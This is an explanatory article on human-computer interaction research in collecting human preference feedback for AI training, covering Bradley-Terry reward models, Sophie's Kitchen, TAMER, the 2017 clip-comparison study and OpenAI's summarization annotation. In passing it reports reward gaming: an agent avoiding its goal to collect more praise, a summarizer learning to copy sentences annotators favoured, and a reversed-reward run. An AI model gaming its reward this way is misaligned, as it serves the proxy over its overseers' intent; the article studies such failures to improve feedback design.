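# Human-computer interaction research in the collection of human feedback for AI training

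## What preference data is and who studied its collection first

Preference data is a collection of human judgements about which of two or more outputs of an AI system is better. AI companies use it to train chatbots, image generators and other systems whose quality nobody can write down as a rule. Typically, an annotator, the person who does the judging, sees a question, such as how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and two replies from a chatbot. Reply A might give three short steps, while reply B is longer and adds a warning about bleach. If the annotator thinks A is better, she clicks it, and her choice is recorded as a judgement.

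That click is a preference comparison. The training record often holds little more than the question, the two replies and her choice. It mostly omits whether she read B to the end or would rather have answered "neither". The interface is everything between her and the record: the screen layout, the wording of the question, the answer scale, the instructions and any aids she gets. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that research on AI training treats this layer as an implementation detail. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, calls it "more of an art than a science", since few people have studied how subtle changes to a screen affect what its users do.

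### From a click to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's clicks to shape a model's behaviour. It relies on people often being able to tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written the better one. Psychologists had used paired comparisons for measurement since the 1920s, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind brought them into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using video clips instead of text. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline for language models as having two main steps, usually after ordinary training on example answers.

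In the first step engineers train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and a reply and returns a single number, the score. People find it hard to give such numbers consistently, so the engineers infer them from comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The probability that an annotator chooses A is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. This S-shaped curve runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the scores are equal.

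Suppose 100 annotators answer the carpet question and 73 of them choose A. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So a 73% preference implies that A scores about one point more than B. A gap of two points would mean that about 88% choose A, and a gap of zero would mean an even split. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as −6 and −7.

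A real training set may hold just one click for a given pair, so engineers adjust the reward model to make the whole set of recorded clicks as probable as possible, rather than working out the score gap for each pair separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the prevalent method. The penalty for each click is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. This penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply already leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. When the chosen reply trails, training pushes more strongly to raise its score relative to the other reply's.

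In the second step the chatbot writes replies to a large stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average score − λ × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have drifted from those it started with, and λ sets the price of drifting. The penalty helps to preserve what the model learned earlier. No annotator has to read the replies at this stage. Her click acts on them only through the scores.

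One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected replies. In others, an AI model compares replies using principles that people wrote. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that this can reduce the amount of labelling but leaves human choices in the process. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats human feedback, AI feedback and checkable rewards all as lossy compressions of the real goal. With human feedback, the loss comes from reducing many judgements, each made in its own context, to one number.

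The interface affects that number. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the course that accompanies his book, Lambert says a reward score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface she used. If a redesigned screen put the bleach warning in plain view and this reduced the votes for A from 73 to 60, the implied gap would fall from 1 to 0.4. Annotators with different tastes could produce the same drop, and the Bradley-Terry formula does not separate the two causes.

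### Three fields with a stake in the click

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of computer systems for the people who use them. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Introduction to human–computer interaction*, date the field to the late 1970s, when personal computers brought software to people who were not programmers. HCI researchers observe how people use systems, develop theories from those observations, and build new interfaces. When a user makes an error, they look for the fault in the design. If an annotator picks the wrong reply because the instructions never defined "helpful", HCI researchers would blame the instructions. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, apply this outlook to AI training. They treat a piece of feedback as a measurement whose variables depend on the design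 of the interface, and they count the annotator's knowledge and exhaustion among the conditions of measurement. They consider pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback.

Visualization researchers study how to show data so that people can read it well. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026) quotes the standard definition of visualization, from a 1999 book by Card, Mackinlay and Shneiderman: "the use of computer-supported, interactive, visual representations of data to amplify cognition." In the field's best-known experiments, from 1984, William Cleveland and Robert McGill ranked ways of drawing the same numbers, such as position, length and angle, by how accurately people read them. *You Can't Publish Replication Studies (and How to Anyways)* (2019) lists later studies that repeat or extend this work. Two replies side by side are also a display, and the annotator has to find the differences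 between them. Shi gives the example of comparing two versions of a computer program, which she would have to read and perhaps run before judging; presenting the same code differently could save her much of that work. Cleveland and McGill could check every reading against the true number, but a preference often has no correct answer to check against, so an experimenter who finds that a new display changes people's choices still has to show that the new choices are better.

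Crowdsourcing means dividing work into small tasks for many people recruited online, and research on it is the closest of the three to the labelling trade. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) reviews the 250 papers that the field's main conference published between 2013 and 2024. Researchers worried about bad answers early on. In user studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, Kittur and colleagues found in 2008 that almost half of the responses were uninformative because they were empty, unconstructive or copied and pasted. Researchers responded with test questions whose answers they already knew, attention checks from survey research, and algorithms that combine several workers' labels into one. Test questions work poorly for preference comparisons, because for many pairs nobody knows the right answer in advance.

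Most of those remedies assume that the worker is at fault. Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017), in *Prototype Tasks*, tested the opposite assumption. They asked seven experienced requesters, the people who post tasks, to design three tasks each, try them on a few workers, read the workers' comments and revise. Then they ran the original and revised versions with workers assigned at random. The requesters compared the results without knowing which version they came from, and preferred the revised version's 51 times and the original's 31 times. Almost half of the workers' comments concerned the task's user interface and accessibility. The evidence is thin because there were only seven requesters, and the significance test treats their 82 choices as independent. Random assignment does rule out the explanation that the revised tasks happened to get better workers.

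The three fields overlap. In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) repeated earlier perception experiments on Mechanical Turk, including Cleveland and McGill's from 1984. *A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) counts the 1984 results as confirmed. So by 2010 researchers had a working method for testing screen designs on a paid online crowd. Oppenlaender and colleagues trace a gradual shift in crowdsourcing research from 2018 towards fairness, explanation and joint decisions by people and AI, and the word pair "crowd-worker" had disappeared from the conference's titles and abstracts by 2023. By then, chatbot makers were spending heavily on the kind of labels the field had first studied.

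### A ladder of evidence

It does not follow from any of this that the screen around the carpet question changes the finished chatbot. The claim that an interface matters can rest on five kinds of evidence, each harder to get than the one before:

1. Description: someone has published what the annotators saw, what the question was and how they could answer.
2. Labels: an experiment varies the interface and measures a change in the recorded judgements.
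3. Reward model: researchers train reward models on the different sets of labels and measure a difference between them.
4. Trained model: they go on to train the chatbot or other system and measure a difference in its behaviour.
5. Practice: a laboratory changes the way it collects feedback as a result.

Researchers often describe feedback interfaces without testing them against each other. Shi, for example, compares six interfaces in a table by what each one samples, shows and records, but does not test them against each other. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies of new RLHF algorithms replace the human with simulated feedback, so these studies have no interface to describe.

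Changes in labels can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats annotation as a form of survey measurement. When the researchers excluded the annotators whose ratings were least consistent, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They changed whose ratings counted but kept the interface the same, so the figure gives an idea of how easily labels change but doesn't measure the effect of any particular design.

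A change in the labels may still barely change the reward model. Some annotators answer on a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert reports that engineers commonly reduce these answers to a simple choice between A and B before training. An interface that moves people from "slightly better" to "much better" then has no effect on the reward model. Random error also does less harm than its frequency suggests. If one click in ten lands on the wrong reply by accident, the 73% preference for A shows up as 68%, and the reward gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.8, but A is still preferred. However, if the layout systematically leads people to pick the longer reply, more data will not average the effect away, and the reward model can learn to score longer replies higher.

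The step from reward model to trained model is the least predictable. Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make a chatbot's training extremely slow if its scores are too close together, such as 0.501 for the better reply and 0.500 for the worse one. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises this minimum tenfold. Some of their proofs cover only a simplified kind of model, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the result. They also show that a reward model that works well for one language model can fail with another.

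Other experiments also found that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to the quality of the chatbot trained with it. In *R-Align* (2026), researchers used each of two reward models with similar benchmark scores to train the same chatbot model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but measured quality kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports the reverse pattern, in which reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark produced chatbots of about the same quality. Quality dropped sharply, however, when the reward model came from a different base model or had trained on different prompts. The benchmarks may be part of the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which calls the discrepancy the "proxy gap", offers a test whose scores track the quality of the trained model more closely than earlier ones did. These experiments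 compare reward models rather than annotation interfaces, but they matter for interface research because an interface that yields a more accurate reward model may not yield a better chatbot, and the only way to find out is to train one.

Laboratories can ignore a well-measured effect or adopt a new interface without measuring anything. Their working conditions do not favour experiments. According to Lambert, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over some six weeks. The instructions are settled beforehand, and the training team is waiting for the data. A trial of two interfaces would have to fit into that schedule. Outsiders would seldom hear of the result, since Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

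## Human reward and video comparisons in agent training, 2003 to 2017

HCI research on teaching computers began with a loop in which a person gives a few labels, looks at what the system has learned from them, and then decides what to label next. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) brought this loop into HCI with Crayons, a tool for designers who wanted to build camera-based interfaces but knew little about image processing. By contrast, annotators who label weekly batches for a data vendor have little contact with the model that learns from their labels.

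A Crayons user trains a classifier that sorts the pixels of an image into classes such as skin and background. She paints a few strokes of each class on a picture, and the program classifies the rest. In an example that Knox later used in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a course he taught at MIT, the first attempt labels too much of a hand as background, so the user paints more skin where the classifier failed. The second attempt finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin, so she corrects it again. Twenty images contain more than a million pixels, but users painted only those that needed correcting, which kept the training set to around 100,000. The classifier had to retrain quickly, because users could not react to its mistakes if retraining took days, as was acceptable elsewhere in machine learning.

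In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) collected studies of systems that learn interactively from users, and argued that researchers should study the users as well as the algorithms. Several of the studies support the idea that people teach better when they can see what the system has learned. In one, people taught a program called CueFlik to recognise a kind of image. Those who saw only the best and worst matches trained significantly better models than those who saw all the images ranked by how well they matched. When the researchers later added an undo function and a visual history of earlier models, users reached better final models in the same amount of time.

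This evidence is at the level of the trained model, the fourth on the ladder, and it predates chatbot training by more than a decade. However, the models were small image classifiers, and each user could watch their own model change within seconds. What the user sees also matters. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments in which people labelled most accurately when the system showed them some context and its own prediction, but not its uncertainty. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases show that an interface can improve a model, but not how often it does.

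### Sophie's Kitchen

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that depends on how well it is doing. Several research groups had let a person supply some of that reward, assuming that people would use it in the way the algorithm was designed for. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, using a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen.

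Sophie is a simulated robot that must learn to bake a cake. It stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another. To succeed, it must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has around 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and return the robot to the start.

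Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value for every action in every state. After each action it updates one value:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best value in the next state − old value)

If all values start at zero and the player sends a reward of 1 just after Sophie picks up the flour, the value of that action in that state rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie takes the action that leads to that state, the value of this earlier action rises by about 0.07, even if the player sends no reward. In this way, rewards gradually spread backwards along the sequence of actions. The algorithm always credits a new reward to Sophie's most recent action.

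The 18 participants had varied experience with machine learning, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up for a positive reward, shown in green, or down for a negative one, shown in red. They could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers told them that they could give only feedback and could not tell Sophie what to do. They played for as long as they wanted, and the researchers paid them $5 to $10 depending on how much of the task Sophie could then do alone. All but one taught her the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

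Many players used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Eight of the 18 players gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object she had last used. The clearest evidence is that fifteen players rewarded the empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Nothing she had done by then could have earned that reward, so they must have meant something like "pick that up". The algorithm ignored which object they had clicked and credited Sophie's previous action, so if she had just put the spoon back, it learned that putting the spoon back was good.

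Players also gave far more praise than criticism, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped criticising her because she showed no reaction to it, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

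Players changed their teaching as they worked out how Sophie learned. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected players to tire and give fewer. Players said in interviews that they had realised their feedback was helping. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects because this "did not seem to be working", and they were right, since the algorithm treated those rewards like any others.

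In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal gave players a separate way to guide Sophie. When a player pointed at an object, Sophie would try actions involving it (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In a new user study, Sophie's learning improved significantly on several measures. The researchers had changed both the algorithm and the interface, so the improvement resulted from both changes together. The first study suggests that changing the interface alone would have achieved little, because its players could already click on objects but the algorithm did not use those clicks.

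Players adapt their teaching to how they think the agent learns, so MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page recommends making the agent's state visible to them, for example by having the agent look at the object it is about to use.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated a person's reward as closer to a label on a move than to a reward from the environment. An environmental reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, which is why Q-learning has to pass values backwards. A human trainer can think ahead, so when she approves of a move in Tetris, she has already considered its effect on the rest of the game. A program can therefore learn to predict her signal as it would any other label.

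Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), repeats these steps:

1. The program reads the trainer's signal since the previous step, which can be positive, negative or zero.
2. If the signal is not zero, the program subtracts the value that its model had predicted for the agent's last action. The difference is the error.
3. It adjusts the model slightly to reduce that error. If the signal is zero it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may simply be satisfied.
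4. It predicts how the trainer would respond to each action now available.
5. It takes the action with the highest prediction and waits for the next step.

In the experiments, the model was a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the stack in Tetris. Suppose the model predicted 0.2 for a move and the trainer pressed the approval key once, which counts as 1. The error is 0.8, so with a step size of 0.01, each weight changes by 0.008 times the value of its feature. The predictions may never reach the trainer's true level of approval, but they only have to rank the actions as she would. TAMER's model thus resembles later reward models, but its use differs greatly because the agent picks the action with the highest predicted approval at that moment and does not add up future reward.

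This short-sightedness protected the agent from a problem caused by trainers giving more praise than criticism. Suppose 70% of a trainer's messages are worth 1 and 30% are worth −1, for an average of 0.4. An agent that adds up future reward would gain about 20 points on average by wandering for another 50 messages, but nothing more after reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It therefore learns to avoid the goal. Amershi and colleagues report that Knox and Stone found this behaviour in 2012 with a simulated frog that people were trying to teach to reach water. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) reported the first successful method for learning from human reward with a longer horizon, but still rated TAMER better on many complex tasks.

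The TAMER interface was simpler than Sophie's. Trainers pressed "p" for positive and "n" for negative, and in Tetris they could press repeatedly to make the signal stronger. While one piece fell, they judged where the previous piece had landed. In instructions published online, Knox and Stone warned trainers not to reward actions they expected but had not yet seen. Sophie's players had tended to do this, and Thomaz and Breazeal had built a channel for it.

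The instructions also offered strategy advice and practice time, and some of the trainers competed for a choice of Russian vodka or a good dinner. In an earlier paper, *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone reported that the Tetris agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. The comparison shows the value of human teaching but provides little evidence about the interface, because every trainer had the same two keys. Knox and Stone advised other researchers that feedback improves when the agent can show the trainer its action or intention, but they did not report a test of this.

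### Two clips and four keys

Sophie and the Tetris agent each learned in a session short enough for a person to sit through, but an agent that learns an Atari game from screen pixels may need thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had the agent play without a person present and used a reward model to score its play. People occasionally compared two short recordings, and the reward model learned from their answers while the agent continued to train.

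The annotator saw two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and answered with the arrow keys:

| Key | Meaning | What the training record held |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left clip is better | A full vote for the left clip |
| Right | Right clip is better | A full vote for the right clip |
| Up | Tie | Half a vote for each clip |
| Down | Can't tell | Nothing |

The "tie" and "can't tell" keys could feel similar to a confused annotator, but a tie pulled the two clips' scores together, while "can't tell" left the reward model unchanged. The Atari instructions asked people to keep "can't tell" to a minimum. An annotator who followed that advice by pressing "tie" when she was lost would have recorded the clips as equally good without having judged them so.

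The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and opened a web address. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because a short clip often does not show what the game is about. The main instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what happened in the clip, not whether one agent had more lives left or had reached a higher level.

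The instructions for each task defined "better". In Breakout, the agent should hit the ball, break blocks and not let the ball drop. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. The contractors were therefore applying the researchers' standard more than their own preferences. This suited the experiment, because the researchers wanted to measure the result against the game's real score, but applying a given standard is easier than deciding which of two chatbot replies is more helpful.

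The reward model gave every moment of a clip a score, and the score of the clip was the sum. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the difference between two clips into a probability, with one adjustment for human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P(left over right) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

The formula predicts at most 95% agreement, however large the gap in scores. The researchers assumed the 10% figure and did not measure how often their contractors made mistakes.

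The program also chose which clips to show. It trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The researchers called this method crude and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. HCI researchers also had reason to be wary of it, because in a study that Amershi and colleagues describe, people teaching a robot found its constant stream of questions annoying, and some said they lost track of what they were teaching. Christiano's contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, taking three to five seconds on each.

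With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari agents had more mixed results with 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated answers based on the real score. The researchers suggest that human answers sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

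The method was attractive mainly because it could teach behaviour for which no score existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The researchers gave the feedback for this and the other new behaviours themselves, so the results show what well-informed judges can do with the interface.

On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers produced a much better agent than simulated answers did. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, an aim that helped it learn to move. But they did not run the task without that instruction, and human and simulated judges may differ in other ways.

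### Why comparisons, and why clips

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could give them absolute scores, especially for the robots and the new behaviours, but they published no measurements of this. Their experiment comparing the two formats used simulated judges, which gave either comparisons or each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to learn. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. The experiment therefore supports comparisons as training data for some tasks, but it cannot show that they are easier for people.

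"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) based the length of its video clips on how long people took to judge them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clip at which this happened. They also trained robots on comparisons of single frames and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. This test measured how changing what the judge saw affected the trained agent, but the judge was a program rather than a person.

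Another test supports a central idea of interactive machine learning, that people should give feedback while a system learns. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies. Comparisons collected throughout training let people judge the agent's new habits as they appeared. The contractors did not need to know that they were correcting anything, and Christiano and colleagues present it as a strength that the method works with people who do not understand the algorithm.

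### What the 2017 interface inherited

Christiano and colleagues write that their way of asking for feedback "closely follows" work by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli from 2012, and that their basic algorithm follows work by Akrour and colleagues. Wilson's group had tested its method only with simulated answers, not with people. Akrour's group asked for judgements of whole runs. By switching to clips, Christiano's team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons while using less than ten times as much human time.

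Christiano and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's work, including a paper from a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function, though in much simpler settings. They do not cite Sophie's Kitchen, Crayons or *Power to the People*. Thomaz and Breazeal's work could have reached them indirectly, since Knox and Stone discuss it and Knox later worked with Breazeal at MIT. The team may also have read the uncited studies, but shared features such as feedback given throughout training are not evidence of influence.

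| | Sophie's Kitchen with guidance | TAMER | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person watches | The agent, live | The agent, live | Two recorded clips |
| What she can send | Reward of any size from −1 to 1 | Approval or disapproval | A choice, a tie or "can't tell" |
| Guidance on the next action | Yes, by pointing at an object | No | No |
| When she gives feedback | Whenever she likes | Whenever she likes | When the program sends a pair |

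The 2017 design dropped guidance, the live view of the learner and the freedom to decide when to comment, but it avoided some problems with human reward. An annotator who likes to encourage the agent still has to choose one clip over the other, so general praise cannot inflate the scores. Because annotators judge finished clips, they also have little opportunity to give a reward meant for the next action. Christiano and colleagues cite neither advantage as a reason for their choice, though the Sophie's Kitchen findings would have supported that choice.

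There were practical reasons to leave guidance out. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that when a person guides an agent by pointing at an object, the agent needs a model of the environment to work out which actions lead to that object. The program for Sophie's kitchen had a list of the five objects by name, but an agent that receives only the pixels of an Atari game has no such list. It also played too much for anyone to watch all of it. Labels were cheap enough that there was little incentive to improve the screen people used to give them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing, and concluded that saving more labels would bring diminishing returns.

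*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) brought back a form of guidance by combining comparisons with recordings of experts playing the games. An agent that explores at random may never do anything interesting, and an annotator can teach it little by comparing two dull clips. The recordings gave the agent better behaviour to start from, but annotators still could not indicate what it should try next.

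Arzate Cruz and Igarashi surveyed work from 2010 to 2019 and found that HCI researchers had not widely adopted interactive reinforcement learning. They cite evidence that guidance is the most natural approach and needs the least experience from the agent. However, HCI studies mostly used grid worlds and a small version of Pac-Man, so it is uncertain how well these advantages extend to agents like Christiano's. Researchers only later built tools for comparing whole groups of clips and ran experiments on how people judge an agent's behaviour.

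## Crowdsourcing methods in OpenAI's summarization and instruction data

In 2019 OpenAI began to collect preference comparisons of text instead of video clips. It paid annotators to read short passages and give opinions on them, a kind of work that crowdsourcing researchers had been studying for more than ten years.

### Checks, votes and stages

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article on a scale from 1 to 7 and suggest improvements. Almost half of the comments were useless, and eight of the 58 workers gave 73% of the responses that the researchers flagged as suspect. In a second experiment, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and write four to six keywords for it before rating it. Cheating on the redesigned task took about as much effort as honest work, and anyone who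 had done the counting knew something about the article.

Useless responses fell from 48.6% to 2.5%, and the median time per article rose from one and a half minutes to about four. The correlation between the workers' ratings and those of experienced Wikipedia administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66, but with only 14 articles, that rise could easily be due to chance. The fall in useless responses was too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain because the two versions also asked for different comments and the researchers did not assign workers to them at random.

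In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether several cheap labels could replace an expert's. In one of their five tasks, ten workers rated the emotions in each of 100 news headlines, and all 7,000 ratings cost $2. On average, the mean of four workers' ratings agreed with the experts as well as a single expert did. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were not enough for fear.

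Snow and colleagues also weighted the votes. They compared each worker's answers with a small set of expert answers to estimate how reliable the worker was. In the simplest form of the method, a vote counts for

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses between two answers gets 0. One 90% worker therefore outvotes five 60% workers. A fuller version of this weighting, which also corrects for workers who say "yes" too readily, raised accuracy by about four percentage points on one task and three on another.

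The researchers then trained a simple program to predict the emotions in a headline. For five of the seven ratings, it did better when trained on one cheap label per headline than on one expert's labels. Snow and colleagues suggest this is because the cheap labels came from many people, whose individual biases partly cancel out.

Those tasks had short answers. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, dealt with open-ended work. Soylent was an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's paragraphs to Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. As a rule of thumb, about 30% of what workers produced on such tasks was poor. One worker, given an essay paragraph full of errors, inserted a single character. Another replaced one word with a list of ten synonyms. Soylent therefore split the work into three stages:

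1. Find: up to ten workers mark passages that need attention, and the program keeps those that at least 20% of them marked.
2. Fix: three to five workers each rewrite a marked passage.
3. Verify: three to five new workers vote on the rewrites.

A lazy worker who both finds and fixes errors will choose the easiest ones. With separate stages, Soylent caught 33 of 49 errors in a set of test paragraphs, compared with 15 for Word's grammar checker. Bernstein and colleagues did not test a single-stage version on the same paragraphs, so the evidence that splitting helps is mostly their experience. The votes were also unreliable. In the shortening task, voters rejected 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites, along with 15 grammatical ones.

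### The best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text and picked the best of four candidate outputs. Offering four candidates makes better use of the time an annotator spends reading the text, but the annotator's choice doesn't show how the three rejected outputs compare with one another.

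The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that contained information not in the post. The researchers added about 100 examples they labelled themselves.

An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped the ratings because good annotators used the scale differently from one another, and because scores drifted as annotators got used to the changing model. Ratings also made cheating easier, since an annotator who always answers 7 looks reliable if most honest scores are 7 or 8.

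Scale AI filtered its annotators with hidden test questions, as crowdsourcing researchers had done. Because the comparisons had no known right answers, the company tested annotators on items where several trusted annotators had agreed. These items came from the original model, so they began to stand out from the real work as training changed the model's writing. Training also continued while the annotators worked, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor annotator's answers by the time the company identified that person.

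With 60,000 labels per summarization task, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source text better than the model's summaries.

The copying model was more accurate than a model trained on human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found the copying model accurate in 26 cases for Reddit and 29 for news, against 8 and 19 for the other model. They had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so the model may simply have learned to produce what the instructions led annotators to prefer. Ziegler and colleagues thought this could not explain why annotators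 ranked copied text above human-written summaries. They suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

The researchers and the annotators often disagreed. For Reddit posts, two researchers chose the same summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher and an annotator did so 38% of the time. Guessing gives 25%. (The 38% comes from the paper's appendix; its main text gives 46%, which the appendix lists as the agreement between annotators.)

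Ziegler and colleagues proposed that future work instead ask labelers what is wrong with a summary or how they would correct it. Two people may disagree about a summary's worst fault and still accept that each has found a real one. The proposal resembles the "find" and "fix" stages of Soylent, which the paper does not cite.

In one run, a programming error reversed the reward. The instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else. The annotators saw this happening but could do nothing about it, and the researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. The researchers suggested giving annotators something like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

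### Closer supervision and a new screen

OpenAI's next project aimed to bring annotators' judgements closer to those of researchers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used their own judgement as the standard for a good summary and hired annotators to apply it. They recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid by the hour rather than per comparison.

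OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few annotators before writing the instructions. New annotators then went through paid training, where for some comparisons they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. These annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements on a video call. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches instead of collecting them while the model was training, which gave them time to check the work, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

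They also built their own website. An annotator first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what she thought each one meant. The researchers had found that this brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would miss. She then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that A was better to confident that B was. She could also comment on the question and explain her choice. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary she preferred, and used the confidence ratings mainly to select clear cases for testing it.

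On one subset of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing between two summaries gives 50% agreement, so these figures need adjusting before comparing them with those from 2019. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, researchers agreed with each other about equally in the two projects, at 0.48 for Reddit posts in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Agreement between researchers and annotators rose from 0.17 (or 0.28, if the main text of the 2019 paper is right) to 0.54. This is a large change in the labels, although the posts and models also differed. The researchers changed the training, the contact, the screen and the dismissals together, so any of these could have caused it.

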